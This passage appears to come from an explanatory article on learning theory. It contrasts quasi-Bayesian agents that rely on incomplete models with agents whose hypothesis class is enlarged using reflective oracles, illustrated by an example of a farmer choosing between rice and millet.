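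Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems without changing states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Kosoy designed the theory for situations in which every complete hypothesis is false but an incomplete model is true. The second test includes such situations, since a Bayesian who is certain of the wrong corner has only a false hypothesis, but neither agent can learn anything there. The agents do learn in the trap test, but the Bayesians' hypotheses in that test include the truth.

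### Enlarging the hypothesis class instead

An alternative is to use reflective oracles to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the truth, as Wyeth and colleagues did in 2025 for players in unknown games. Such a player can learn to predict its actual opponents, whereas a quasi-Bayesian is guaranteed only the maximin value of its partial description.

The difference can be large. The farmer in the first section guarantees an average harvest of 2 by choosing randomly between rice and millet. Suppose every season is in fact wet. A Bayesian farmer whose hypothesis class includes this possibility soon learns to plant only rice and harvests 4, while a farmer whose only incomplete model is the table of yields still averages 2.

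The gap narrows if the second farmer adds the model in which every season is wet with probability at least 3/4. Rice is then worth at least 3, and a farmer who plants it because of that guarantee actually harvests 4. So a quasi-Bayesian can also exploit regularities, as long as its list includes a model that captures them.

Incomplete models have the advantage that they can be true while describing only part of the environment. A real agent can't consult a reflective oracle, so it has to use an approximation, and the hypotheses it can then compute will again leave out some environments, possibly the true one. A short list of partial descriptions avoids this problem as long as one of them is true. Appel and Kosoy's market can be computed when there are finitely many models and outcomes, although the computation may be slow.

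A larger hypothesis class doesn't help with irreversible mistakes either, because a Bayesian agent can make one even when the truth is among its hypotheses.

Other researchers keep the hypothesis class unchanged and accept some error. Appel and Kosoy discuss bounds with a per-round penalty proportional to the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. These bounds typically require the hypothesis to be approximately right everywhere, but realistic approximations tend to work well in some regions and fail in others. An incomplete model can leave behavior in those other regions unspecified.

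An agent could also combine the two answers by learning partial laws with Kusum's predictor, which uses a reflective oracle, and applying a worst-case rule to whatever those laws do not specify.

The size of the hypothesis class an agent needs depends on what it is trying to learn. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, suggests that with enough computing power, a learning algorithm could include a human mind among its hypotheses but come nowhere near including the whole world. An algorithm that works only under realizability could then learn to imitate a person, and so reason about a world it can't model directly.
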